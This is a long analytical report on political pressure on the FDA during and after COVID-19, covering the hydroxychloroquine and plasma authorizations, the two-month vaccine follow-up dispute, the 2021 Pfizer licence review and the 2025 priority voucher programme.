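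Later trials did not support the authorization as the FDA had written it. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and found in 2021 that 24 per cent of each group died within 28 days. A later American trial found that antibody-rich plasma, given early, kept some people out of hospital, but the August EUA was for patients already in hospital.

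### Why recusal gave no protection

The pressure took several routes in each case.

| Route | Hydroxychloroquine | Convalescent plasma |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with Hahn | Navarro's repeated arguments; an Oval Office meeting in April with two of the drug's supporters | White House meetings about timing; the call with Trump on 22 August |
| Instructions within HHS | Charrow's order to Bright, by Bright's account | A request to keep the White House press team informed about timing |
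| Outside petitioners | Henry Ford's request, the online petition, the senators' letter | None that the subcommittee described |
| Public statements | Press conferences and tweets from March onwards | The tweet of 22 August and the next day's press conference |

The recusals and job changes of May 2020 could not block any of these. The hydroxychloroquine EUA came seven weeks before Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, so there was not yet a programme role to withdraw from. By August the arrangements were in place, but neither Hahn nor Marks had a programme post that would have required recusal, so both could properly work on plasma and both could be pressured over it.

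Recusal also did not apply to the people putting pressure on the FDA. On 10 August Paul Mango, the HHS deputy chief of staff for policy, told a senior FDA official to make sure the White House communications team had the latest expected date for the plasma EUA. Mango's post gave him a seat on Operation Warp Speed's leadership team. He had no vote on authorizations, so he had nothing to recuse himself from, but he could still send messages to the FDA.

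The applicants were not independent of the government either. BARDA, which is part of HHS, requested the hydroxychloroquine EUA, and Robert Kadlec, a senior HHS official, gave notice of the request for plasma. As HHS secretary, Azar therefore oversaw both the applicant and the regulator in each case. Drug companies can complain to the secretary about FDA decisions, but they are outside his department.

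Parasidis and colleagues argue that the loose legal standard, combined with the demand for action in an emergency, leaves EUAs especially exposed to political influence. They also point out that the FDA's independence is a norm, not a legal requirement. Presidents and health secretaries had mostly respected it. In 2011, health secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA on a morning-after pill, reportedly the first time a cabinet member had overruled one of its drug-approval decisions. In 2020, the FDA signed the hydroxychloroquine and plasma authorizations itself, without being formally overruled, which makes the influence harder to prove than an override would have been.

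The FDA withstood the campaign to restore hydroxychloroquine's EUA, which was the longer and more aggressive of the two. By then it had results from large randomised trials and had published its reasons for revoking the EUA, so a reversal would have been hard to explain. It had no comparable trials when it issued the EUAs for hydroxychloroquine in March and plasma in August. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that good evidence protected the reviewers better than the rules about who could hold which job did.

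### The reviews the FDA had not published

Outsiders could not always tell how good the FDA's evidence was. In November 2020 the GAO reported that the agency did not consistently publish its scientific reviews when it issued EUAs for treatments. Of the four it had issued by 9 November, only the one for plasma came with a memo setting out the evidence. The FDA officially published such details for hydroxychloroquine only when it revoked the authorization.

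The FDA gave broader authorizations to the treatments with weaker evidence. It had a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, but at first authorized it only for severely ill hospital patients. It authorized plasma for any hospital patient with COVID-19, although it had no well-controlled randomised trial. It cited no clinical trial data for hydroxychloroquine, yet authorized it for any adult in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 who could not join a trial. There may have been good reasons for this, such as the FDA's long experience with hydroxychloroquine, but without the reviews nobody outside the agency could judge them.

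GAO recommended that the FDA find ways to publish its safety and effectiveness reviews uniformly, as it does for ordinary approvals, and seek new legal authority if necessary. FDA officials agreed this would be useful but said laws protecting trade secrets and confidential commercial information might prevent them from releasing the same material every time. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

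On 17 November, a few hours before GAO released its report, Hahn announced that the FDA would post its reviews, according to Inside Health Policy. BioCentury's *FDA to post data on COVID-19 therapeutic, vaccine EUAs* (2020) attributed the move to public criticism as well as to GAO. The agency then published review summaries for one earlier treatment and the next two it authorized, and detailed decision memos for the first two vaccines. GAO judged that this met the intent of its recommendation, which it marked as implemented.

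The FDA released its plasma memo with the authorization. Hahn still misstated the treatment's benefit, but other scientists could check his claim against the memo, and he corrected it within a day. The public had waited two months, and needed a lawsuit, to see the review behind the hydroxychloroquine authorization.

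## The dispute over two months of vaccine safety data

In September 2020 the FDA and the White House disagreed over how long a company had to follow its vaccine trial volunteers before it could get an EUA. Unlike hydroxychloroquine and plasma, which were treatments for sick people, the vaccines were for healthy people. The FDA wanted a median follow-up of two months after the last dose. That would push any authorization past the presidential election on 3 November, and officials above the FDA delayed its guidance by about two weeks.

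### Why the FDA chose two months

A median follow-up of two months means that at least half of the vaccinated volunteers have gone two months or more since completing the course. Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time for a reaction to appear and for doctors to investigate it.

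Peter Marks said the reactions he had in mind included Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*). Transverse myelitis was already a concern because AstraZeneca had paused its trials in September after a British volunteer fell ill with symptoms that the company's chief executive reportedly called consistent with it, according to BioPharma Dive.

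The follow-up also mattered for assessing efficacy. The body's first antibodies peak within about four weeks of vaccination, and natural immunity to coronaviruses is fairly short-lived. A trial that stopped counting cases after a month might therefore measure protection that was about to fade.

Two months of safety data was a compromise. A licence usually called for six months, and the World Health Organization had drafted a three-month standard for emergency use. Krause and Gruber accepted that some of the vaccines were novel and that this was a reason to wait longer. They settled on two months because of the pandemic's toll and the FDA's long experience of when vaccine reactions appear.

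The follow-up period was one of several requirements in the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). The agency also wanted about five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group. A vaccine can in principle make a later infection worse, and reviewers needed enough severe cases to tell whether they were more common among the vaccinated. Companies were to maintain their placebo groups for as long as feasible after an emergency authorization. The FDA also said it expected to hold a public meeting of outside advisers before authorizing any COVID-19 vaccine.

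### How the guidance got stuck

The FDA told companies about the two-month standard informally during the summer, while they were designing their trials. The formal guidance had to pass through HHS and the White House. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reconstructed what happened next from Hahn's interview and officials' messages.

From about mid-September, Hahn and his staff had several meetings and calls with Alex Azar, the health secretary, and two of Azar's aides, Brian Harrison and Paul Mango. Azar and his aides, none of whom was a doctor, asked about the timeline and the scientific reasons for the guidance. Hahn's chief of staff, Keagan Lenihan, still hoped to publish it on 23 September, when Hahn was due before a Senate committee. Her messages show that the draft went to Mango on 21 September and that she expected him to "take a quick look and clear".

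Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, was among those who objected to the 60 days. He sent Hahn to discuss the text with a group that included Mango. The group asked for changes, but Hahn refused. He thought the content should stay scientific, and that the press would find out about any change, which would damage public confidence. On 23 September, Meadows reportedly phoned Hahn to say that the White House would not approve the guidance because it would delay a vaccine. That evening President Trump called the guidance "a political move" and told reporters that the White House "may or may not approve it".

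Over the following weekend Marks sent Hahn the World Health Organization's draft and pointed out that it was stricter than the FDA's. On 29 September he wrote that the ambiguity was "creating more problems than a decision one way or the other", and proposed that they decide by the end of the day whether to give up on the guidance. He also sent a colleague an early draft of an appendix to briefing papers.

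The FDA was preparing those papers for the 22 October meeting of its vaccine advisory committee. The appendix summarised the advice the agency had already given companies and contained the two-month sentence word for word. The FDA posted the papers on 6 October. Hahn told the White House that they were coming but did not ask for permission. Lenihan warned Mango that reporters would probably connect the papers with "the guidance we couldn't get out".

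Once the standard was public, blocking the guidance achieved very little. Meadows phoned Hahn later that day to say the guidance was approved, and the FDA published it within hours of the briefing papers, according to *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Trump tweeted that the guidance was "another political hit job".

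GBH (2020) reported that two administration officials, speaking anonymously, said nobody had blocked the guidance and it had simply finished its review. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the messages or the president's remarks. Azar's staff were entitled to ask for the scientific reasons behind an important standard. But by Hahn's account, the White House's objections were mostly about how soon a vaccine could be ready, and he recalled Meadows asking him to "shrink" the timeline as much as possible.

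The FDA prevailed partly because it had told the companies about the two-month standard first. They were already collecting the data, and the guidance was not legally binding. The agency still needed everyone else to know the standard, and it could tell them in a routine document.

### Why the rule put authorization after the election

Pfizer began its phase 3 trial on 27 July and gave the two doses 21 days apart. The first volunteers could complete the course on 17 August at the earliest, and could not reach two months after their second dose until the middle of October.

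The median volunteer joined too late to reach two months of follow-up after the second dose by 3 November. Half of the volunteers would have needed that dose by about 3 September, but BioPharma Dive reported that only 12,000 of roughly 29,000 had received it by 14 September.

A rough projection puts the likely date at about 17 November. Those 29,000 people had all enrolled by 11 September, so their second doses were due by 2 October. If clinics gave the remaining 17,000 doses at a steady pace, 15,000 people had received their second dose by about 17 September, two months before the projected date. That was half of the 30,000 people Pfizer had first planned to enrol. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in mid-October that he expected to reach the mark in the week of 17 November (*An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla*).

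| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Pfizer's phase 3 trial begins |
| 3 September | Latest date for half the second doses, if the rule was to allow an EUA by election day |
| 14 September | 12,000 volunteers have had a second dose |
| 3 November | Election |
| 4 November | Data cut-off for the first efficacy analysis |
| 14 November | Half of the main safety group has passed two months |
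| 20 November | Pfizer applies for an EUA |
| 10 December | Advisory committee meets |
| 11 December | FDA issues the EUA |

Pfizer made the required median follow-up harder to reach by expanding the trial to 44,000 people, because late enrolments lowered the median. By 27 October it had enrolled more than 42,000 people and given about 36,000 of them a second dose, according to UPI (2020). The FDA's briefing document for the December committee meeting (FDA, 2020) reported that on 14 November only 43.9 per cent of all vaccine recipients had passed eight weeks of follow-up. The share was 50.6 per cent among those who had enrolled by 9 October, a group of 37,586 people, and Pfizer met the rule because the FDA agreed to count that group. The choice was reasonable, since the group was larger than the whole trial as first planned and a stricter reading would have penalised Pfizer for recruiting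 more volunteers. It also shows that an evaluator keeps considerable discretion even after publishing a numerical threshold.

The rule turned out to make no difference to whether a vaccine could be authorized before the election, although CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* and most other coverage attributed the delay to it. Pfizer's first efficacy analysis used data up to 4 November, the day after the vote. Moderna, the other leading company, had said that it could not apply before 25 November, Medical Xpress (2020) reported. To authorize a vaccine by 3 November, the FDA would have had to act without knowing whether any vaccine worked. In September, though, nobody could be sure that the results would come too late, and Bourla was still predicting one by the end of October.

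### Who backed the FDA from outside the chain of command

The president could dismiss Hahn, and Azar could take back the delegated power to issue emergency use authorisations. Neither had as much control over the FDA's career staff, the companies or the outside scientists who monitored the trials and advised the agency.

The career officials had spoken out first, starting in August, when Marks told Reuters that he would resign if the government authorized an unproven vaccine. On 10 September, eight senior officials warned in their joint statement in *USA Today* that the agency would lose its credibility if there was real or perceived interference. Ten days after the guidance came out, Krause and Gruber wrote in their article that shortening the two-month follow-up "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorization. Their office would review the applications, so an official who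 later wanted to shorten the follow-up would have had to contradict the FDA's own reviewers in public.

The companies' support was more surprising, because a company that expects to be first to market would normally welcome a lower standard. In early September, nine vaccine makers pledged to apply only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their product was safe and effective. They needed people to accept the vaccine, and they had their other products to think about. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who sat on Pfizer's board, said he could not imagine a company undermining the FDA's role, because drugmakers needed public affirmation of that role more than anything else.

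The pledge did not specify two months, so a company could have kept it and still applied with one month of data. Outsiders pressed for more. On 25 September, 65 health experts wrote to Bourla urging caution, and six days later he backed away from his talk of being ready by October, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute whose fellows were among the signatories. The letter may have influenced him, but Pfizer also knew what the FDA would require. In October, drug companies endorsed clear FDA standards, Pharmaceutical Executive (2020) reported.

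Each large trial also had an independent data monitoring board, a committee of experts who could see which volunteers had received the vaccine. Pfizer's board reviewed the unblinded data every week and could recommend stopping the trial. Pfizer could not see the unblinded data, but the board would tell the company, at points fixed in advance, whether the vaccine had met the criteria for success. This kept early results away from executives and politicians, so they could not use them to lobby.

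Pfizer's plan had a stopping rule for the danger that the vaccine made disease worse. It applied if a split of severe cases at least as bad as the one observed had a probability of 5 per cent or less, assuming that the vaccine made no difference. With equal groups, each severe case is then like a coin toss:

- If the first four severe cases are all in the vaccine group, the probability is 1 in 16, or 6.25 per cent. That is below the 11 per cent level for an alert, but not low enough to stop.
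- If the first five are all in the vaccine group, the probability is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, and the rule applies.

Writing the rule down beforehand left less to argue about if bad news came.

The advisory committee was the most public of these supports. About two dozen outside experts would question the company and the FDA for a day in a livestreamed meeting, then vote. *US experts debate Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine in live event* (Ahmed, 2020) called the meeting an exercise in transparency that no other regulator matched. The FDA usually follows the committee's advice, according to RAPS (2020). The agency also promised to post its briefing papers at least two business days before the meeting so other scientists could check the analysis. Anyone who wanted to force an authorization on weak data would have had to do it in public.

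All of these people could make interference expensive, but none could forbid it.

### Eight cases against 162

By 14 November, 170 volunteers without signs of earlier infection had developed confirmed COVID-19 at least seven days after their second dose. Eight were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The FDA's document also gives the time over which researchers watched each group, in person-years (one person followed for one year): 2,214 for the vaccine and 2,222 for the placebo. The rates were therefore:

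- vaccine: 8 ÷ 2.214 = 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years
- placebo: 162 ÷ 2.222 = 72.9 cases per 1,000 person-years

efficacy = 1 − (3.6 ÷ 72.9) = 0.95, or 95 per cent

The plausible range for the vaccine's efficacy was 90.3 to 97.6 per cent, so it comfortably cleared both parts of the FDA's June threshold. Of ten severe cases after the first dose, nine were in the placebo group. The FDA found no safety concern that would prevent an EUA. It noted four cases of Bell's palsy, a temporary facial paralysis, in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group, but four was no more than doctors would expect in that many people.

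The extra follow-up did not change the conclusion about efficacy, which the first analysis of 94 cases already supported. No serious harm emerged in the second month either. But nobody could have known that in September, so the extra follow-up was still a worthwhile precaution.

### The December ultimatum

Pfizer applied on 20 November. Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows called Hahn and Marks to his office the same day. The advisory committee met on 10 December and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead.

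Early the next morning, Trump tweeted at Hahn to "Get the dam vaccines out NOW". Meadows texted Hahn three times, asking him to call. News organisations then reported that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine by the end of the day. Hahn publicly called those reports untrue. He was less categorical in his 2022 interview with the Select Subcommittee, where he described a "very demonstrative" call in which Meadows began a remark that might have been about his job, and hung up when Hahn asked what he meant.

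The FDA issued the EUA that day. Whatever Meadows said, he said it after the committee had voted and the FDA had decided, so it could have changed the hour of the announcement but hardly the decision itself. It still did some damage, because the public read about a threat to the commissioner's job on the day he was asking people to trust his judgement.

### Did the FDA's caution cost lives?

More than 260,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the end of November 2020, and the winter wave was still rising. Critics of the FDA, such as the economist Alex Tabarrok, have long argued that regulators worry too much about the victims of a bad product, whom everyone sees, and too little about people who die waiting for a good one. This argument was especially strong for the elderly. An 85-year-old in a nursing home was in far more danger from the virus than from any likely side effect, and might gladly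 have taken the vaccine with only one month of safety data.

The two-month rule probably cost about ten days. Pfizer had the data for a convincing efficacy result on 4 November and for the safety requirement on 14 November. The FDA then took 21 days to review the application. A crude estimate of the lives at stake multiplies the number of deaths per day by the share of the population that could have had a dose, the vaccine's efficacy and the days gained. In January 2021, when earlier vaccination would have had its effect, about 3,000 Americans died each day. The first US shipment was 2.9 million doses, for a population of about 330 million:

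3,000 × (2.9 ÷ 330) × 0.95 × 10 days ≈ 250 lives

That assumes recipients were as likely to die as the average American. If they had been ten times as likely, the figure would be ten times as high.

| Days gained | Recipients at average risk | Recipients at ten times average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10, without the two-month rule | 250 | 2,500 |
| 21, with authorization on the day Pfizer applied | 530 | 5,300 |
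| 31, with both | 780 | 7,800 |

These figures treat first doses as fully protective, which strengthens the critics' case, and leave out infections that vaccinated people would otherwise have passed on, which weakens it. They also count only the first shipment. About 25 million people had received a dose by the end of January, and the benefit would have been several times larger if the whole campaign had run ten days earlier. It is doubtful that it could have, because an earlier EUA would not have made the factories produce any faster. But clinics had used less than a quarter of the doses delivered by the end of December, so an earlier start might have let them sort out their problems sooner. The two-month rule plausibly led to between a few hundred and several thousand additional deaths.

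Its defenders point first to rare harms. If none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 in *n*. About 9,500 of the 18,801 vaccinated people in Pfizer's main safety group had been followed for at least two months, so the trial could rule out a late reaction more common than about 1 in 3,200. If one person in 2,000 had developed a serious nerve disorder five or six weeks after the second dose, and the FDA had authorized the vaccine too early to notice, vaccinating 100 million people would have made 50,000 of them ill.

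The same arithmetic limits the defence of the two-month wait, because no trial of this size could have found a harm affecting one person in 100,000, however long the FDA waited. mRNA vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men, but doctors recognised this only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

The other defence of the wait is that it protected public trust, which was low in the autumn of 2020. In May, 72 per cent of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they would definitely or probably get a vaccine. That share fell to 51 per cent in September and recovered to 60 per cent by late November. The country had roughly 250 million adults, so each percentage point represented 2.5 million people, nearly as many as the first shipment could cover. If an authorization that looked rushed had permanently deterred even one per cent of adults, the harm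 could have outweighed the benefit of starting ten days earlier.

The polls cannot prove that the rule raised trust, because between September and late November Pfizer and Moderna also announced excellent results and the election took place. But the fall to 51 per cent came while the president was promising a vaccine by a "special date", and it is hard to believe that dropping the safety standard at his insistence would have helped.

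The ten-day delay seems reasonable given what the FDA knew in September. The three weeks of review are easier to criticise, since Britain finished nine days sooner using results from the same trial. The FDA spent part of that time reanalysing the company's raw data and preparing for the public meeting. It could perhaps have held the meeting a week earlier without weakening the reanalysis or the preparation.

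### Nowhere to report interference

Several FDA officials knew in September 2020 that people above them were delaying a scientific standard, but none filed a formal complaint inside the agency. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) reports that the FDA and three other health bodies, including the National Institutes of Health, could not identify any formal internal allegation of political interference from 2010 through 2021.

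Staff at three of the four bodies, including the FDA, nevertheless told the GAO in interviews and through a confidential hotline that they had seen what they took to be interference. Some had not reported it because they feared retaliation or did not know how, and others assumed that their leaders already knew. That assumption would have been correct in the dispute over the two months of data, since the commissioner himself was under pressure.

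None of the four agencies had a procedure that defined political interference or explained how to report it. Without a definition, it is hard to tell interference from ordinary supervision, and the September dispute had elements of both. In a later review of the same agencies, the GAO reported experts' view that influence becomes improper when it interferes with scientific integrity or is meant to distort the science behind a decision. By that test, Azar's aides could properly ask why the FDA wanted 60 days, but it would be improper for the White House to demand fewer because of an election.

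The GAO made seven recommendations, and HHS agreed with them. In December 2023 the FDA adopted a definition and a reporting procedure. Training has gone more slowly. HHS launched an optional course in January 2025, and by March 120 FDA employees had taken it, out of a workforce that Hahn had put at more than 17,000.

A reporting procedure would have done little to help Hahn, because the pressure came from his superiors. He told the Select Subcommittee that the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of HHS, because he found it problematic that others could reverse the agency's scientific decisions. The GAO did not recommend removing that power.

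## When the regulator sets the pace: the 2021 Pfizer licence and the priority vouchers

Making the FDA independent of HHS, as Hahn suggested, would have protected it from health secretaries but not from its own leaders. In 2021 Peter Marks, who had resisted the White House's timetable a year earlier, pressed his reviewers to license Pfizer's vaccine sooner than they thought wise. In 2025 a new commissioner, Marty Makary, set up a priority voucher programme that promised selected companies very fast decisions.

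### Marks takes over the Pfizer review

Pfizer's vaccine had been in use under an EUA since December 2020, and the company wanted a full licence. Marion Gruber directed the FDA's vaccine office, which would review the application, and Philip Krause was her deputy. Both reported to Marks. Krause (2024), in *Written Testimony of Philip R. Krause, M.D*, recalled that the three agreed in June 2021 to aim for a decision in mid-October, three months ahead of the FDA's deadline. In early July Marks asked for an earlier date. Gruber and Krause consulted their reviewers and the offices handling statistics and manufacturing, and offered 15 September.

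Marks wanted to finish about three weeks before that, according to Thomas Massie, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee's hearing on the review, *Follow the Science?* (2024). The table counts days from 16 May 2021, when Pfizer completed its application.

| Decision date | Where it came from | Days after application |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2022 | The FDA's timetable for a priority review | 245 |
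| Mid-October 2021 | Agreement between Marks, Gruber and Krause | about 150 |
| 15 September 2021 | Gruber and Krause's revised offer | 122 |
| About 25 August 2021 | Marks's request | about 100 |
| 23 August 2021 | The FDA licenses the vaccine | 99 |

The reviewers still had work to do on the vaccine's risk of heart inflammation, or myocarditis. Gruber told the committee's investigators that Pfizer would have to study the risk further after licensing. Her office had to review the plans for those studies, including start and end dates. The law also required a plan for testing the vaccine in children, which the heart risk had complicated. She confirmed that Marks was asking her to do this work in less time.

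Gruber also said that Marks and Janet Woodcock, then acting commissioner, had talked to her about vaccine mandates. The subject had never come up in a vaccine licensing decision before, and she recorded the discussion in writing. Marks partly confirmed her account in February 2024, when he testified that there was an acknowledgment that "an approval could allow vaccine mandates to occur" (quoted in House Oversight Committee, 2024). An employer's wish to require a vaccine has no bearing on the legal test for a licence.

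Marks and Woodcock then took the review away from Gruber and Krause, and Marks led it himself. The FDA licensed the vaccine on 23 August for people aged 16 and over. The next day the defence secretary ordered the armed forces to be vaccinated.

### Did the FDA lower its standards?

A June 2024 report by the Republican majority on a House Judiciary subcommittee accused the Biden administration of pressing the FDA to "cut corners, and lower agency standards", according to a press release quoted by Heartland Daily News (2024), a conservative outlet. At the hearing two days later, Massie said the FDA had removed its two best vaccine experts "because they wouldn't do what the politics wanted them to do".

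The FDA maintained that it had moved quickly without relaxing its standards. When Republicans asked Marks in 2024 why he had pressured the two officials and then removed them, he replied that the process "needed to move as rapidly as possible", according to the House Oversight Committee. When the news broke in 2021, Pink Sheet's *COVID Vaccine BLA Review ‘Sprint’* reported that former FDA officials found Marks's hands-on role unusual but not inappropriate, though some wanted close monitoring in case he overrode the review staff's judgement.

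The evidence of pressure over the timetable is strong, because Krause and Gruber described it first-hand and Marks did not really deny it. The evidence that the FDA lowered its standards is weaker. The agency had the longer follow-up that a licence normally requires, and it made Pfizer study myocarditis after licensing, as Gruber had wanted. The dispute was about when the reviewers could finish, and Marks did not override a finding that the vaccine was unsafe. The majority's theory about mandates also needs qualifying. Massie said that nobody could legally require a vaccine without full approval, but Justice Department lawyers had concluded in July 2021 that employers and universities could require one under an EUA. A licence mattered more for the armed forces, because without one the president would have had to waive troops' right to refuse.

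Marks had reason to hurry. The Delta variant was filling hospitals, and in a June 2021 poll by the health research group KFF, about three in ten unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. But the case for speed was weaker than in December 2020, when every day without authorization kept the vaccine from people who wanted it. By the summer of 2021, anyone aged 12 or over could get it free. An earlier licence could save lives only by persuading people who had declined the vaccine, or by helping others compel them to take it. Those are reasonable aims for a health department, but an FDA official who adopts them has taken on part of the job of the programme set up to accelerate vaccines. According to Massie, Marks told Woodcock that he had Operation Warp Speed to live up to.

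The FDA also licensed the vaccine without a public advisory committee meeting like the one it held in December 2020. So the 2021 dispute stayed largely inside the agency, and the public learned the details only when congressional investigators published them.

Krause's testimony explains why reviewers object so strongly when a superior steps in. The vaccine office is the highest level of the FDA with specialised expertise in vaccines. The centre director above it oversees many other kinds of product and rarely knows as much about any one of them. The director may legally overrule the office, but Krause thinks the reason should almost always be to keep standards consistent between products. When a director overrules it for other reasons, staff learn that their work may not count, and the explanation usually has too little detail for anyone to check. Reviewers can appeal, but at great risk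 to their careers.

Krause was defending his own office, and his rule would make it hard to correct a team that really was too slow. A modest safeguard would require the director to put any order to go faster in writing, with reasons, and attach the team's reply to the published decision. Marks could then still act in an emergency, and everyone else could see what he had done.

### A booster date before the booster review

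On 18 August 2021, five days before the licence, senior federal health officials announced a plan to offer booster doses to adults from the week of 20 September. Woodcock signed the statement. The plan depended on the FDA finding a third dose safe and effective, but Pfizer had not yet finished applying for one. Once officials had told millions of people when to expect a booster, a refusal or even a delay by the FDA would have looked like a failure.

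Krause describes how the FDA decides whether a vaccine may be sold, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should take it. This separation should have helped, because a body that did both might be slow to act when problems appeared in a vaccine it had already urged people to take. Woodcock's signature blurred the division because she was backing a plan to use boosters that the FDA, which she led, had yet to judge.

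On 31 August the FDA announced that Gruber and Krause would leave that autumn. Two weeks later they and other scientists argued in *The Lancet* that the evidence did not yet show that the general population needed boosters. Fox News' *Workers fired over vaccine compliance ‘stinks of hypocrisy’* (2024) reported Krause's later testimony that he had left in protest over political pressure.

This time the FDA consulted its advisory committee. On 17 September the members voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously supported them for people over 65 and those at high risk of severe disease. Five days later the FDA authorized boosters for these groups and for people whose work exposed them to the virus. It extended them to all adults in November, without another committee meeting. The committee had therefore narrowed the announced plan for about two months, a larger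 effect than Gruber and Krause had achieved from inside the agency.

When Gruber left, Woodcock appointed Marks to take over Gruber's responsibilities as well as his own, according to Gruber's interview with the House Judiciary Committee. Marks, who already had the power to overrule the vaccine office, was now also running it.

### Do deadlines lead to unsafe approvals?

The Pfizer review was a single case, and the vaccine already had an unusually long safety record. Ordinary drugs provide better evidence on the effect of a fixed date. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by set deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90 per cent of them within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

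In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether these deadlines affected drug safety. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and counted how many the makers later withdrew for safety reasons or had to label with a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that 14 of the 97 drugs approved close to the deadline had one of these problems, compared with seven of the other 216.

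An odds ratio compares the two groups. The odds are the number of drugs with a problem divided by the number without:

odds ratio = (14 ÷ 83) ÷ (7 ÷ 209) = 5.0

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The paper also gave separate odds ratios of 5.5 for withdrawals and 4.4 for black box warnings. These estimates were very uncertain because there were so few problem drugs. The figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been anything from 1.3 to 27.8.

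The FDA objected that its own database of approval times differed from the study's. Woodcock, who then ran the drug centre, also rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said. She called the deadlines guidelines, and another senior official had recently authorized managers to miss them if necessary.

Carpenter published a correction that summer. He admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of its own, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

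| Version | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times | Odds ratio for any serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs | 5.0 |
| Corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | about 3.4 |

These odds ratios do not adjust for differences between the drugs. A drug with worrying data takes longer to review, so it may both reach the deadline and have problems after approval because it was a hard case, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter himself said that nobody could point to a particular drug and show that two more months would have made the difference.

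Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012, which also drew criticism. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they saw as errors in its data and added factors it had left out. They found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the critique came partly from inside the agency being criticised, but the objection about hard cases is a good one.

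The research therefore gives some reason to worry about fixed dates, but it does not prove that they cause harm. Carpenter called deadlines "stand-ins for pressure" to approve, CTV News reported. If so, the pressure behind a date matters as much as the date. Woodcock pointed out that a reviewer can meet a deadline by refusing a drug. Refusing is much harder, though, when the agency's leaders have publicly chosen the drug as a national priority.

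### The priority vouchers

Makary's programme made exactly that kind of choice. He announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher in June 2025. A company with a voucher could expect a decision on its drug in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis, moving production to the United States or lowering prices. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, describes how the process was meant to work:

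1. The FDA awarded a voucher for one specific application, which the company could not sell or transfer.
2. The company sent in its data in parts as they became ready, and had more contact than usual with FDA staff.
3. The review team wrote its own recommendation.
4. A council discussed the recommendation with the agency's senior leaders, much as a hospital's specialists meet to discuss a cancer patient.
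5. The FDA centre responsible for the product made the final decision under the ordinary legal standards.

Much of the time saving was supposed to come from reviewing manufacturing data while clinical trials were still running. Makary called it inefficient to wait for trial results before checking matters the FDA could have settled earlier. This is the most convincing part of the plan, and it resembles how Operation Warp Speed ran development steps in parallel.

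In January 2026, Makary told a conference that he wanted the FDA to show "the same level of urgency" as it had with Operation Warp Speed (Eglovitch, 2026, *Makary's priorities*). But the FDA did not run Operation Warp Speed, and in 2020 it made an effort to stay out of the programme's decisions, including by having Marks briefly recuse himself from vaccine reviews. Under the voucher programme, the FDA both picked the products to speed up and ruled on them, the combination of jobs that the recusal was supposed to prevent.

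Critics disputed how much the council left to the scientists. Formally, the centres kept the final decision. But pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) reported that Reuters had described the council as a group of political appointees who oversaw reviews and had a central role in speeding up approvals. These descriptions could both be accurate, because a centre can sign the approval while the people who control its director's career decide when it should be ready. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reported that Peter Lurie, the former FDA official who had objected to the dual roles in 2020, accused the programme of ceding review decisions to political appointees.

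The choice of drugs also raised the suspicion that vouchers rewarded companies for meeting President Trump's demands to cut prices or invest in the United States, neither of which affects whether a drug works. In April 2026 Trump signed an executive order to speed up treatments for serious mental illness, and the FDA gave vouchers to three companies developing psychedelic and related drugs. The programme had given the president a simple way to speed up the review of a class of medicines he favoured.

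Some of the objections came from inside the FDA. Richard Pazdur, its best-known cancer-drug regulator, became head of the drug centre in November 2025 and announced his retirement about three weeks later. Press reports, based largely on unnamed sources, linked his departure to disagreements with Makary and said he had questioned whether the voucher programme was legal. In January the Associated Press reported that other FDA officials had legal and ethical concerns about the programme, according to Eglovitch. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, later called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as quoted in RAPS's *DIA*. Even the industry wanted more openness about the pilot, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

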